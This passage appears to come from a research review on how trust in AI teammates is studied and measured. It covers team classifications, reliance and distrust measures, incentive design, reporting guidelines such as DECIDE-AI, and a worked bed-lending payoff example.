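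| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely together and share leadership | One person and five to seven AIs fight enemy ships in the game *Netrek*, where only the AIs capture planets |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads one AI, and they have to interact to finish the task | A person and an AI each control part of a kitchen in the game *Overcooked* |
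| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share leadership | They pass the ball and score goals in the car-football game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share leadership | Three or four people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

Trust involves different decisions in these teams. Someone labelling photographs can check each of the AI's suggestions and reject it before it has any effect, while a *Rocket League* player has to pass the ball before seeing what the AI will do with it. An explanation with each suggestion might help the labeller, but the player would have no time to read it.

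The papers tested 58 combinations of members, and 34 of these paired one person with one AI. None combined several people with several AIs. In 20 papers, the team's goal was to win a game. The AI advised people in 32 studies but managed them in only two, so there is little experimental evidence about workers whose shifts or tasks an AI assigns. No team had an outside leader, such as an employer who chooses the AI and decides whom to blame for its mistakes.

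### Experiments without conflicting goals

None of the studies involved negotiation, which the classification used by Hughes and Habli defines as parties in conflict settling their differences by dealing with each other. People and AI did not deliberately hold opposing views in any of them, so these experiments hardly test whether people trust an AI whose goals conflict with their own. A *Rocket League* player may doubt how accurately the AI shoots, but not which side it is on. The squadron leader whose helicopter went to someone else's casualties, by contrast, faced conflicting goals.

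Part of the gap comes from how researchers define a team. Members of a human-AI team share a goal by definition, so researchers who set a person's interests against an AI's have reason to call their work something else. Hughes and Habli searched for the phrase "human-AI team" and close variants, and kept only papers with it in the title or keywords. Chiou, Lee and Su wrote about "human-agent cooperation", and Mutzner and colleagues about "human–AI cooperation". Experiments with conflicting interests exist but don't fill the gap, because Chiou kept the conflict in her simulated hospital low, and the players in the group game could not see what the supposed AI had contributed.

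The counts also depend on one person's judgement, since Hughes coded the papers alone. The dataset lists Georganta and Ulfert's fitness-app paper as one person with one AI, which leaves out its second study, of three-member teams. Hughes and Habli, who propose a checklist for describing teams, acknowledge that their categories needed some reinterpretation to fit AI. They also calculate that a strict definition, which requires an AI teammate to be more than a tool and to have abilities that people lack, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies.

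### What 104 studies looked at

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025. The largest group (22%) dealt with teamwork in general rather than a particular industry. Games accounted for 19%, aviation and the military for 12%, emergency response for 11% and health care for 9%.

Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift since 2020 towards higher-stakes settings, but the evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. They classified studies by the setting of the task or the intended use of the AI, so an experiment in a simulated intensive care unit counts as health care. They traced the shift by mapping keywords against publication dates, and a paper can have "healthcare" as a keyword even if no patient was at risk.

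They also gave each study one main subject. Performance was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15 and explainability with 13. Ethics, which included responsibility and accountability, was the least common, with five. None of the nine categories covers who chose an AI, how an organisation introduced it or what staff gain by using it. Some studies may have dealt with these questions, but the counts don't show which. The trust category also counts reliance or compliance as trust, so it may include studies that never asked anyone about trust.

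Kargarnovin and colleagues say they chose a systematic review partly because it includes an assessment of each study's quality. They later report that they made no formal assessment because the studies were too different for a single scoring system. That is a fair reason to avoid one score, but the review then presents weak and strong findings without distinguishing them.

For example, they write that lower affective trust in an AI newcomer is "strongest in pairs" and that a third teammate stabilises trust. But in Georganta and Ulfert's averages, the gap in affective trust between human and AI newcomers was smallest in pairs.

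### Risk and repeated measurement

By the usual definition, people can only trust an AI if they have something to lose. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) checked 46 user studies from 2012 to mid-2022 and found an element of risk in 78.3%. This was usually points that participants could win or lose (45.7%) or a bonus for good performance (21.7%). Only one study used a task that was itself risky, taking apart a battery of the type used in electric vehicles.

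Some of the other researchers relied on participants to imagine the danger, for instance by treating a driving simulator like a real car. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that people who faced no consequences demonstrated trust at all. This objection is strong when a study measures trust by participants' choices, because they lose nothing by accepting every suggestion. It is weaker for questionnaires, since participants can still say how far they would trust the car on a real road.

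A third of the studies measured trust only once. Another 63% measured it more than once during the task, which in most cases probably lasted minutes or hours rather than months. A single measurement can mislead. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe research in which trust fell quickly when an AI became less accurate and only partly recovered once its accuracy returned. A researcher who measured trust only at the end would find that people distrusted an accurate system, and might wrongly blame the interface or the users' temperament.

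Most of the studies that Mehrotra and colleagues checked (67.4%) used participants without expertise in the task. More recent research has the same weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Of these, 20 used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI. The two reviews selected papers differently, so their figures don't show a trend.

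### Rival measures of reliance

About 40% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed measured trust by asking people about it, 26% by observing behaviour and 20% both ways. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI at the right times. Someone may rate an AI highly just because it agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis prefer to check, case by case, whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

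Researchers disagree about how to measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Ten of the 22 papers took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and counted how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Another ten took account of what people thought before they saw the advice. The remaining two examined whether the AI's influence had improved or worsened people's decisions.

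Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer to 20 yes-or-no questions. A participant has already given the same wrong answer to 15 of them and doesn't change her mind. She starts with the right answer to the other five and keeps it on four. By the traditional measure, she followed wrong advice on 16 of the 20 questions, so her over-reliance is 80%. A newer measure, relative self-reliance, covers only the five questions she first answered correctly. She kept four of those answers, so she scores 80% for good judgement. Depending on the measure, a paper would describe her as gullible or independent. Johnson's definition of over-reliance differs from Gor and colleagues' in much the same way.

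The newer measure separates the AI's influence from mistakes that people would have made anyway, but it can depend on very few cases, such as the five in this example. It also requires people to answer before they see the advice. That is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but a bank employee may see the AI's refusal of a loan before forming any opinion of the customer. Finally, the measure needs a right answer, which doesn't exist for much of what people now ask AI to write or design.

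Raees and Papangelis included only papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Most of these papers also collected ratings, but the review did not pool the results to see how closely ratings and behaviour agreed. The review therefore gives good reason to measure behaviour, but less reason to stop using questionnaires.

### Cooperation and distrust

Measures of reliance work well for an AI with a fixed, narrow job. The National Academies committee thought them less suitable for teams, whose members don't fully control each other, and recommended measuring cooperation as well. In the example of the two hospital wards, a researcher would record how often the manager lends a bed that she could have used herself. A count of accepted suggestions would miss this information about conflicting goals.

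But the manager may lend without trusting the agent, just as people may rely on an AI they don't trust. A researcher could ask her before each decision how likely she thinks the agent is to lend. If she lends as readily when she says 20% as when she says 80%, her trust in the agent does not explain her cooperation.

The committee also wanted researchers to measure distrust separately. Influential questionnaires, such as Jian, Bisantz and Drury's from 2000, treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. The committee suggested that suspicion may be a different state of mind from looking for reasons to trust, and that people switch between the two. For example, a manager who thinks an AI is poor at forecasting can check its forecasts, but if she suspects that someone has hacked it, she may disconnect it however accurate it has been.

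As evidence, the committee cited studies in which a highly reliable system failed and people's trust then split into two clusters. People's general tendency to trust did not explain the split well. An average would hide such a split. If half of a group rates its trust at 6 out of 7 and the other half at 2, the average is 4, although nobody gave that rating.

Two clusters can also form on a single scale, so they don't prove that distrust is a separate attitude. People who score high on both trust and distrust would be better evidence, and the committee cites other research that found the two to be distinct but related. But a nurse who trusts a sepsis model's warnings and suspects that managers use its records to judge her work might distrust only her managers, not the model. A questionnaire on distrust therefore has to specify whom or what respondents distrust, and what they fear will be done.

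Researchers have practical reasons to track distrust even if the theory remains unsettled. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe research on human-AI teams in which distrust spread faster and lasted longer than trust. Yet of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, only 14% looked at distrust or at trust that was too high or too low.

### Whether to measure trust at all

Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, questioned whether measuring trust in AI is useful. Nobody can say what separates a trust rating of 5 out of 7 from a 6, or whether that step equals the one from 4 to 5. The same rating of a self-driving car could be about the risk of arriving late or the risk of a fatal crash. A designer who learns that one kind of explanation gets higher trust ratings on average still doesn't know what else the product needs. Benk and colleagues add that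 researchers often use Jian, Bisantz and Drury's questionnaire to measure trust in AI, although it was meant for automation.

Benk and colleagues propose two alternatives, which they illustrate with an orthopaedic clinic whose AI looks for small fractures. In the first, researchers would measure trust repeatedly over time in every relationship around the AI and combine the results. These relationships would include the doctor's trust in the AI and the patient's trust in the doctor and the AI together. Like any average, the combined figure could hide a serious disagreement, for instance between a doctor and a patient. The separate ratings would be more useful, and Benk and colleagues do suggest looking for the relationships where trust is lowest.

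Their second proposal is to stop measuring trust and instead study what helps people use an AI well, such as useful explanations and the chance to challenge its output. A patient might dispute a predicted fracture because his hand isn't swollen, and the doctor could reply that a break that small doesn't always cause swelling. Researchers would count these exchanges, time how long the patient and doctor take to agree, and record changes in how competent the patient thinks the doctor and the AI are.

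That last measure is nearly the same as trust. The others are no easier to interpret than a rating. For example, quick agreement may mean that the explanation was good, or that the patient didn't dare to argue with a doctor.

Benk and colleagues also go too far in arguing that researchers who don't understand the numbers cannot compare conditions within an experiment. If researchers randomly assign enough people to two versions of an AI and give them all the same questionnaire, a clearly higher average for one version shows that something about it raised the ratings. They can learn this without knowing how much trust one point represents. The objection is much stronger when applied to comparisons of scores from different experiments.

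Raees and Papangelis would replace trust ratings with measures of appropriate reliance, which have a clearer link to good decisions. But reliance measures alone would miss the insurance clerk's distrust of the fraud detector. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest combining tested questionnaires with observations of behaviour, which is better for research on context.

### Which contradictions reflect context

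The National Academies committee thought that differences in payoffs could explain some of the seemingly contradictory findings about trust, but chance can also produce contradictions. Suppose calling a teammate an AI lowers trust by 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers comparing two groups of 26 people, about the size of Johnson's groups, would get a statistically significant result less than one time in five. If two laboratories each ran this experiment in the same context, there would be about a 30% chance that one reported an effect and the other didn't.

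| Findings that differ | How context might explain it | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An advocacy group valued the manure-detection model, but a regulator had little use for it | The regulator could act only on violations | The two received differently filtered detections, and the group had helped develop the model |
| Nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than doctors did | Nurses had more training and feedback | There were only 15 interviewees, and more of the nurses had helped develop the programme |
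| Clinicians tolerated false alarms from TREWS, but radiologists in Brisbane lost patience with theirs | TREWS replaced a worse system | The products differed, and nobody measured the Brisbane AI's accuracy |
| Higher stakes increased reliance on wrong advice in Johnson's experiment but reduced requests for advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' | Only the second let people answer "I don't know" | Johnson had 52 participants, and the two studies measured reliance differently |
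| An AI label lowered cognitive trust in pairs but not in teams of three | A second human may reassure people | The difference is within the range of chance, and recruitment differed |
| An AI label lowered some trust ratings but not contributions to a shared account | Players could not see the AI's choices | One study measured attitudes and the other behaviour |

Context is the most convincing explanation in the first two rows, because both groups dealt with the same AI. The regulator's legal limits explain its response particularly well, though that case concerns usefulness rather than trust. In the TREWS comparison, context and product quality are equally plausible explanations. The results on team size may not conflict. Those on the AI label could both be correct, since people can trust a teammate less and still contribute as much.

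The conflict over stakes is harder to resolve. Researchers could repeat Johnson's X-ray task at both levels of stakes, with and without an "I don't know" option, and use the same measures throughout. If this option changes the effect of higher stakes by 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 1,400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited more than twice that number across their five experiments, so a study of this size is feasible.

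## How to document the decision context and goals of a study

A repeat of Johnson's X-ray experiment would help explain the conflicting results on stakes only if the researchers recorded possible causes, such as the options people had and the consequences of a mistake. Several tools exist for recording such details, but each covers only part of what matters for trust.

### What the existing tools cover

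Hughes and Habli propose a checklist of twelve questions for describing a human-AI team. The right-hand column gives the answers for the two hospital wards, where a manager and an AI agent each decide every evening whether to lend spare beds.

| Question | Possible answers | The two wards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people and AIs are in the team? | Any number | One of each |
| What is the intended field of application? | For example, health care or aviation | Health care |
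| What is the team's overall goal? | Open | Get both wards through the night |
| What do the people do? | Open | The manager runs one ward |
| What do the AIs do? | Open | The agent manages the other ward's beds |
| How do people and AIs interact? | Open | Each chooses without knowing the other's choice |
| How do members depend on each other's work? | Pooled (each contributes without interacting), sequential (one acts before the next), reciprocal (two go back and forth) or intensive (all work together) | Pooled |
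| Could members swap roles? | Yes (divisional) or no (functional) | Yes |
| Who leads? | An outsider, one member, members in turn, or several at once | Both, each for one ward |
| How does information flow? | Through a central member, along a hierarchy, or freely | Freely, if at all |
| Does physical location matter? | Open | No |
| How long does the team last? | One event or long term | Long term |

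The checklist shows that this team is unusual, since none of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli classified had pooled interdependence. But the answers would be the same for the assurance and conflict versions. In the assurance version, the manager should lend if she is more than 75% sure of the agent, while in the conflict version she always scores more in a single round by keeping her beds. The checklist has no questions about stakes, conflicting goals or blame. Hughes and Habli call it an initial step and invite other researchers to add to it.

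Payoff tables, or situation structures, distinguish the two versions. The National Academies committee proposed designing test environments around them. A researcher would choose the kind of decision to study, then build a task with the matching payoffs. A simulated hospital and a simulated air base could test the same decision if their payoffs matched. Two hospital simulations with different payoffs would not count as replications of each other. The committee expected the tables to help researchers judge how widely a finding applies.

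Lending a bed takes several steps, but a payoff table shows it as a single act. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) recommends Coactive Design, a method for planning joint work between people and machines, for identifying how team members depend on each other. Designers list the steps of a task in an interdependence analysis table and use colours to rate who can perform each step and who can support it.

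| Colour | Whoever performs the step | Anyone in a supporting role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do it alone | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute, but needs help | Can supply the help that the step requires |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

If the agent forecasts discharges with 85% accuracy, its cell is yellow. The manager's cell is also yellow if she can correct the forecast, for instance because she knows a patient's daughter can't collect him until Monday. Designers then work out what each party has to see, predict and influence. Here, the manager needs to be able to see the forecast and change it before the agent acts on it. The colours do not show who can block a step. A senior nurse who can veto transfers may neither perform nor support them, but her veto affects how much the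 manager risks by agreeing to one.

Tielman and colleagues also offer guidelines, which grew out of three workshops in 2023 and 2024. They advise researchers to match their measures to their definition of trust, so a study that defines trust as an attitude should ask people about it and not infer it from reliance. They want studies to include some risk, such as points lost for wrong decisions, and to measure trust over time. A single recommendation from a healthy-eating app, for example, doesn't give people the chance to adjust their trust in it that weeks of advice would.

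They are less convincing when they recommend that researchers define a goal for the team and align its members' goals. It is useful to say whether a waiter robot serves its own tables or helps a particular waiter. But a researcher who always aligned goals could never study the conflict version of the bed decision, and the National Academies committee had good reason to question the assumption that teammates share goals. Researchers should report how far the members' goals agree.

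Experimenters control payments more directly than any other part of the payoffs. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online crowd workers made decisions with AI. Base pay appeared in 83 of them and bonuses in 52. Only 12 discussed how payments might have affected the results, and only 5 described how the researchers had explained the payments to participants. In one study, researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants, then paid it to everyone. The promise matters more than the actual payment for interpreting such a study, because participants didn't know about the change while they worked.

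Kaur and colleagues propose a framework with five steps: stating the purpose of the incentives, setting the base pay, designing any bonus, asking participants what they thought of the pay, and considering how the pay affected the results. They provide a public repository of payment schemes and a fill-in template for the first three steps.

They also applied the framework to two finished studies. In one, participants planned trips with advice from an AI and earned £0.20 for each accurate answer. Kaur and colleagues considered a higher bonus for being right when the AI was wrong, but rejected it because the original researchers wanted to see how people relied on the AI without such encouragement. Such a bonus could have a large effect. If there are two possible answers and the bonus doubles when the AI is wrong, a participant should overrule the AI when she thinks the chance that it is wrong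 is above one in three, rather than one in two. The framework covers only money paid to crowd workers, so it leaves out other rewards and penalties, such as a manager's criticism.

Clinical researchers have a more detailed tool, DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* after a consensus process with 151 experts. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report who made the final decision and how, what training users had, which version of the AI they used and how its output appeared to them. They should also report when and why users departed from the AI's recommendations, and any changes to the system during the study.

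DECIDE-AI does not cover users' trust. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, its developers left it out because there is no commonly accepted way to measure trust in a clinical AI. That is a fair reason not to require a particular questionnaire, but researchers can still report which one they used and when they gave it.

### One record for each decision

The record below combines these tools. Entries marked "added" do not come from any of them. A study with several important decisions needs a record for each, because the same manager and AI may have matching goals in one decision and conflicting goals in another.

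| Field | What to write down | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Who makes the decision, who can overrule or block it, and who introduced the AI | Decision-maker: DECIDE-AI. Leadership: Hughes and Habli. Overruling, blocking and introduction: added |
| Options | Every choice open to each party, including waiting or declining to answer | Choices: National Academies. Waiting and declining: added |
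| Information | What each party knows when choosing, including what it knows about the other | Data and output: DECIDE-AI. What the parties can see of each other: interdependence analysis |
| Goals | The goals of the person, the AI, the team and the organisation, and where they conflict | Team goal: Hughes and Habli, Tielman and colleagues. Conflicts: National Academies. Separate entries for each: added |
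| Outcomes | What each combination of choices yields to each party, who else bears the result, and whom the organisation blames | Payoffs: National Academies. Other people and blame: added |
| Stakes | What participants can really gain or lose, both as announced and as paid, and what they only imagine | Payments: Kaur and colleagues. Risk: Tielman and colleagues. Real and imagined stakes kept apart: added |
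| Accuracy | How often the person and the AI are right on their own, and how often both are wrong on the same case | AI's version and earlier performance: DECIDE-AI. Overlap: National Academies |
| History and future | Training, time already spent together, and how long members expect to continue | Training and use: DECIDE-AI. Life span: Hughes and Habli. Members' expectations: added |
| Other people | Colleagues, managers and outsiders whose opinions of the AI reach participants | Added |
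| Changes | The date and nature of any change to the AI, the work, the rules, the team or its goals | AI and work: DECIDE-AI. Rules, team and goals: added |
| Measures | The definition of trust, the questions asked, the behaviour observed, and when | Tielman and colleagues |

Most of the additions reflect experiences in real workplaces that a description of the AI and its users' tasks would leave out. Radiologists in Brisbane worried about liability if they dismissed an AI's mark, clinicians began using the TREWS sepsis alarm because a colleague endorsed it, and some of Team Agent's users resented having had no say in its introduction.

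### The record of a bed-lending study

Suppose researchers recruit 60 ward managers for a computer simulation of the assurance version. Their record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Who decides | The manager decides for her ward and the agent for the other. Nobody can reverse a choice before morning. The researchers chose the agent |
| Options | Lend spare beds or keep them |
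| Information | Each party sees its own ward's admissions. Each learns the other's choice in the morning, whatever it chose itself. The manager knows how both wards score points |
| Goals | Manager: a high score for her ward. Agent: a high score for its ward. Team and hospital: a high combined score |
| Outcomes | Both lend: 4 points each. Both keep: 3 points each. Only one lends: 0 for the lender and 3 for the other. Nobody criticises either party for a shortage |
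| Stakes | Real: 10p per point, so at most £8 over the session. Imagined: patients who have no bed |
| Accuracy | In forecasting admissions, the manager is right on 80% of evenings and the agent on 85%. Both are wrong on 10% |
| History and future | Half an hour of training and no earlier contact. The session lasts 20 simulated evenings, but the manager doesn't know which is the last |
| Other people | None. Managers work alone and hear no opinions of the agent |
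| Changes | None. The agent lends at random on 80% of evenings, whatever the manager does |
| Measures | Before each choice, the manager estimates the chance that the agent will lend. She answers a trust questionnaire at the start, after 10 evenings and at the end. The researchers count lending separately |

The entry on accuracy shows that the two forecasters are wrong on the same evenings more often than the 3% (0.2 × 0.15) expected if their errors were independent. This limits what the manager can gain from knowing when to trust the agent's forecasts.

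Writing down each party's goals separately reveals a conflict that is easy to miss because the same outcome is best for the manager, the agent and the hospital. If the manager thinks the agent will lend with probability *p*, lending is better for her own ward when *p* is above 75%. The hospital's score counts both wards' points. Its expected score is 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) if she lends and 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) if she keeps her beds, so lending is better for the hospital when *p* is above 37.5%. If she is 60% sure the agent will lend, keeping her beds is better for her ward, but lending is better for the hospital. Management might attribute her decision to keep them to distrust of the AI, even if they agree with her about how likely the agent is to lend.

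In this study, the agent lends on 80% of evenings, so a manager who notices this should lend too.

### What happens when the blame changes

Suppose only the entry about blame changes. Whenever a manager lends and her ward runs short, she now has to explain herself to a senior nurse from her own hospital, which she would give up two points to avoid. Lending without getting a bed in return is now worth −2 points to her instead of 0. She should lend only if 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is at least 3. This requires *p* to be at least 5/6, or about 83%, so an agent that lends on 80% of evenings is no longer reliable enough.

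The hospital could also share the loss or blame her for refusing to lend. Each arrangement gives a different prediction.

| Who takes the blame | How sure the manager must be | Average from lending, if the agent lends 80% of the time | Average from keeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 75% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| The manager, if she lends and runs short (costs her 2 points) | 83% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| The hospital, which gives her ward 2 points if she lends and runs short | 50% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
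| The manager, if she keeps her beds and the other ward runs short after lending (costs her 2 points) | 50% | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Small differences in confidence can then produce a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the managers' estimates follow a bell curve around 80%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If they care only about their own points and blame, about 84% of them would lend when nobody takes the blame, but only about 25% would if they had to explain a shortage.

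Lending should drop sharply, but the manager's estimates of the agent should stay the same, because its behaviour has not changed and they see its choice every morning. Their ratings on a trust questionnaire could still fall a little, because trust depends partly on a person's goals and the manager now also wants to stay out of trouble. A researcher who counted only lending would conclude that trust had collapsed.

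The last two rows of the table show the opposite problem. In both, a manager who is 55% sure of the agent should lend, in one because the hospital protects her if the agent lets her down, and in the other because she fears criticism for refusing. Frequent lending would be weak evidence of trust in either case.

The entry on information also affects this prediction. If managers learned the agent's choice only on evenings when they lent, those who stopped lending would get no more evidence about the agent. Their estimates would not change even if the agent improved, so blame could eventually leave them with mistaken beliefs about it.

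### Finding decisions through fieldwork

A researcher can draw up a payoff table only for a decision she knows about. The National Academies committee recommended using fieldwork to find decisions but did not set out a procedure. Earlier field studies suggest how to begin.

One way to identify the decisions people make when using a system is to look for workarounds. At Duke, the nurses who relayed Sepsis Watch's warnings avoided calling doctors at the end of a shift. They had to decide each time whether to call now or wait, with possible downsides for the patient, the doctor and the nurse's standing with that doctor. A reader could not learn about this decision from the software's specification alone.

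Researchers can also ask about specific events, as Qadri and colleagues did with Team Agent's users. On the wards, a researcher could ask a manager about the last time she refused to lend a bed, and the last time she lent one and regretted it. The researcher should also ask about uneventful evenings, because asking only about bad experiences would make conflict seem more common than it is.

Records of when staff overrule an AI can provide more cases. The review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends documenting how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations. These records will miss people who disagree with the AI but follow it anyway, so researchers also need interviews.

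After identifying a decision, a researcher can work out its structure without asking anyone to assign points to it. She could ask the manager, "If you knew the other ward would lend tonight, would you lend or keep your beds?" A manager in the assurance version would lend, and one in the conflict version would keep the beds. The researcher should ask several managers, because some may care more than others about the next ward. She also needs to ask the supplier or the hospital what the agent maximises and who can change that objective.

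Staff may also point out options that the researcher has missed. For example, a choice between lending and keeping leaves out the early borrowing that Chiou describes. Tielman and colleagues recommend involving users, developers and decision-makers in both the design and the evaluation of studies. Managers could try an early version of the simulation and list any actions they wanted to take but couldn't.

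This kind of fieldwork can be brief. Elish's earlier study of Duke's sepsis project took about 35 hours of observation and interviews. That may be enough to find a few decisions worth testing, but not to estimate how often each occurs. The best decisions for an experiment are those that come up regularly and that experienced staff would disagree on.

### Burden, false precision and hidden goals

Researchers leave out much of what existing guidelines recommend. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, and none cited the guideline.

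Nine of the papers appeared before the guideline came out in May 2022, so their authors could not have followed it. The nine that appeared after that month were hardly more complete, averaging 8.4 out of 28 on the AI-specific items in the published scores, compared with 8.2 for the earlier nine. The later papers came out within about a year of the guideline, so many of their authors had probably designed their studies before it was published. Some of the 19 studies also compared algorithms, which leaves little to report about users. Even so, publishing a longer checklist is not enough to get researchers to complete it.

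The combined record is less work than it looks for an experiment, because researchers have to choose the options, payments and measures before they start, and each entry in the bed-lending example takes only a few sentences. Journals could ask for it as an appendix. In a workplace study, several entries will be hard to complete, and researchers should be free to write "not known" rather than leave them blank, so that readers can tell whether the study found that nobody took the blame or didn't look into it. If the full record is too much work, the outcomes, stakes and measures are the most important fields to keep, because without them readers can't tell whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in trust.

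A second objection is that payoff tables make guesses look like measurements. The researcher can only guess that an awkward talk with a senior nurse carries a penalty of two points, but she can calculate how large the penalty would have to be to change her prediction. If the agent lends on 80% of evenings, keeping becomes the better choice once the penalty for blame exceeds one point. A point is worth 10p in the simulation, and most managers would probably give up more than that to avoid the talk. The prediction is therefore more reliable than the two-point guess, provided that managers care about the money and not about winning. Where a ranking of the outcomes is enough, researchers should report only the ranking.

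A precise record can also describe a situation that participants did not experience, as may have happened with Johnson's larger bonus and frightening story. Researchers should ask participants afterwards what they thought they could gain or lose. Kaur and colleagues recommend exit surveys about pay and motivation, although people may not know or admit how much money influenced them.

Hidden goals are the hardest to document. A manager may keep a bed free because she expects an inspection, but she may not tell a researcher hired by the hospital. She may talk more freely to an outsider who promises not to identify her ward, or to someone who asks what managers in general do. Researchers can also compare her answers with bed records. If she says she lends beds whenever she can, but her ward often has empty beds while the next one is full, they have a reason to ask again. The published record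 may have to describe blame by role, since staff at a small hospital could easily work out who criticised whom.

People may also discover their goals only when using the AI requires them to make a choice. A hospital manager might not know how much she values her ward's independence until an AI agent starts requesting its beds. Researchers should therefore date their entries and add new ones without overwriting the originals.

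Dated entries also guard against explanations chosen because they fit the results. If lending falls and the researcher then learns that managers were worried about an inspection, the worry may have caused the fall or may only seem to explain it. A goal recorded before the results came in deserves more weight than one that emerges later, which is a reason to run another study in which some managers expect an inspection and others don't.

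### Whether records make findings easier to compare

Hughes and Habli, Kaur and colleagues, and Tielman and colleagues all expect better descriptions to help the field, but none of them tested whether their tools make findings more comparable. DECIDE-AI has been useful to reviewers, however. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* counted how many of its AI-specific items each of six studies addressed, and used the counts to look for patterns in how ready the systems were for clinical use.

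This shows that reviewers can assess different studies against the same list, but not that studies with similar entries produce similar results. A hospital would need to know whether they do before applying another hospital's findings about trust. A complete record can also leave too many possible explanations, as it would for the conflicting results on stakes.

Researchers could first test the record by having two people independently fill it in for the same published papers. If the two often disagreed about the goals or payoffs, the record would not be a reliable way to match studies. Hughes coded the papers for his review by himself, so it is unclear whether two people would agree even on simpler features such as who leads a team.

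A stronger test would use the bed-lending simulation. Ten laboratories could run the version in which nobody takes the blame, and ten others the version in which managers have to explain a shortage, all with the same number of participants. If the record includes the context that matters, lending should differ more between the two groups of laboratories than within them, and results within each group should vary about as much as expected by chance. If laboratories with identical records still got very different results, the record would be missing some important part of the context.
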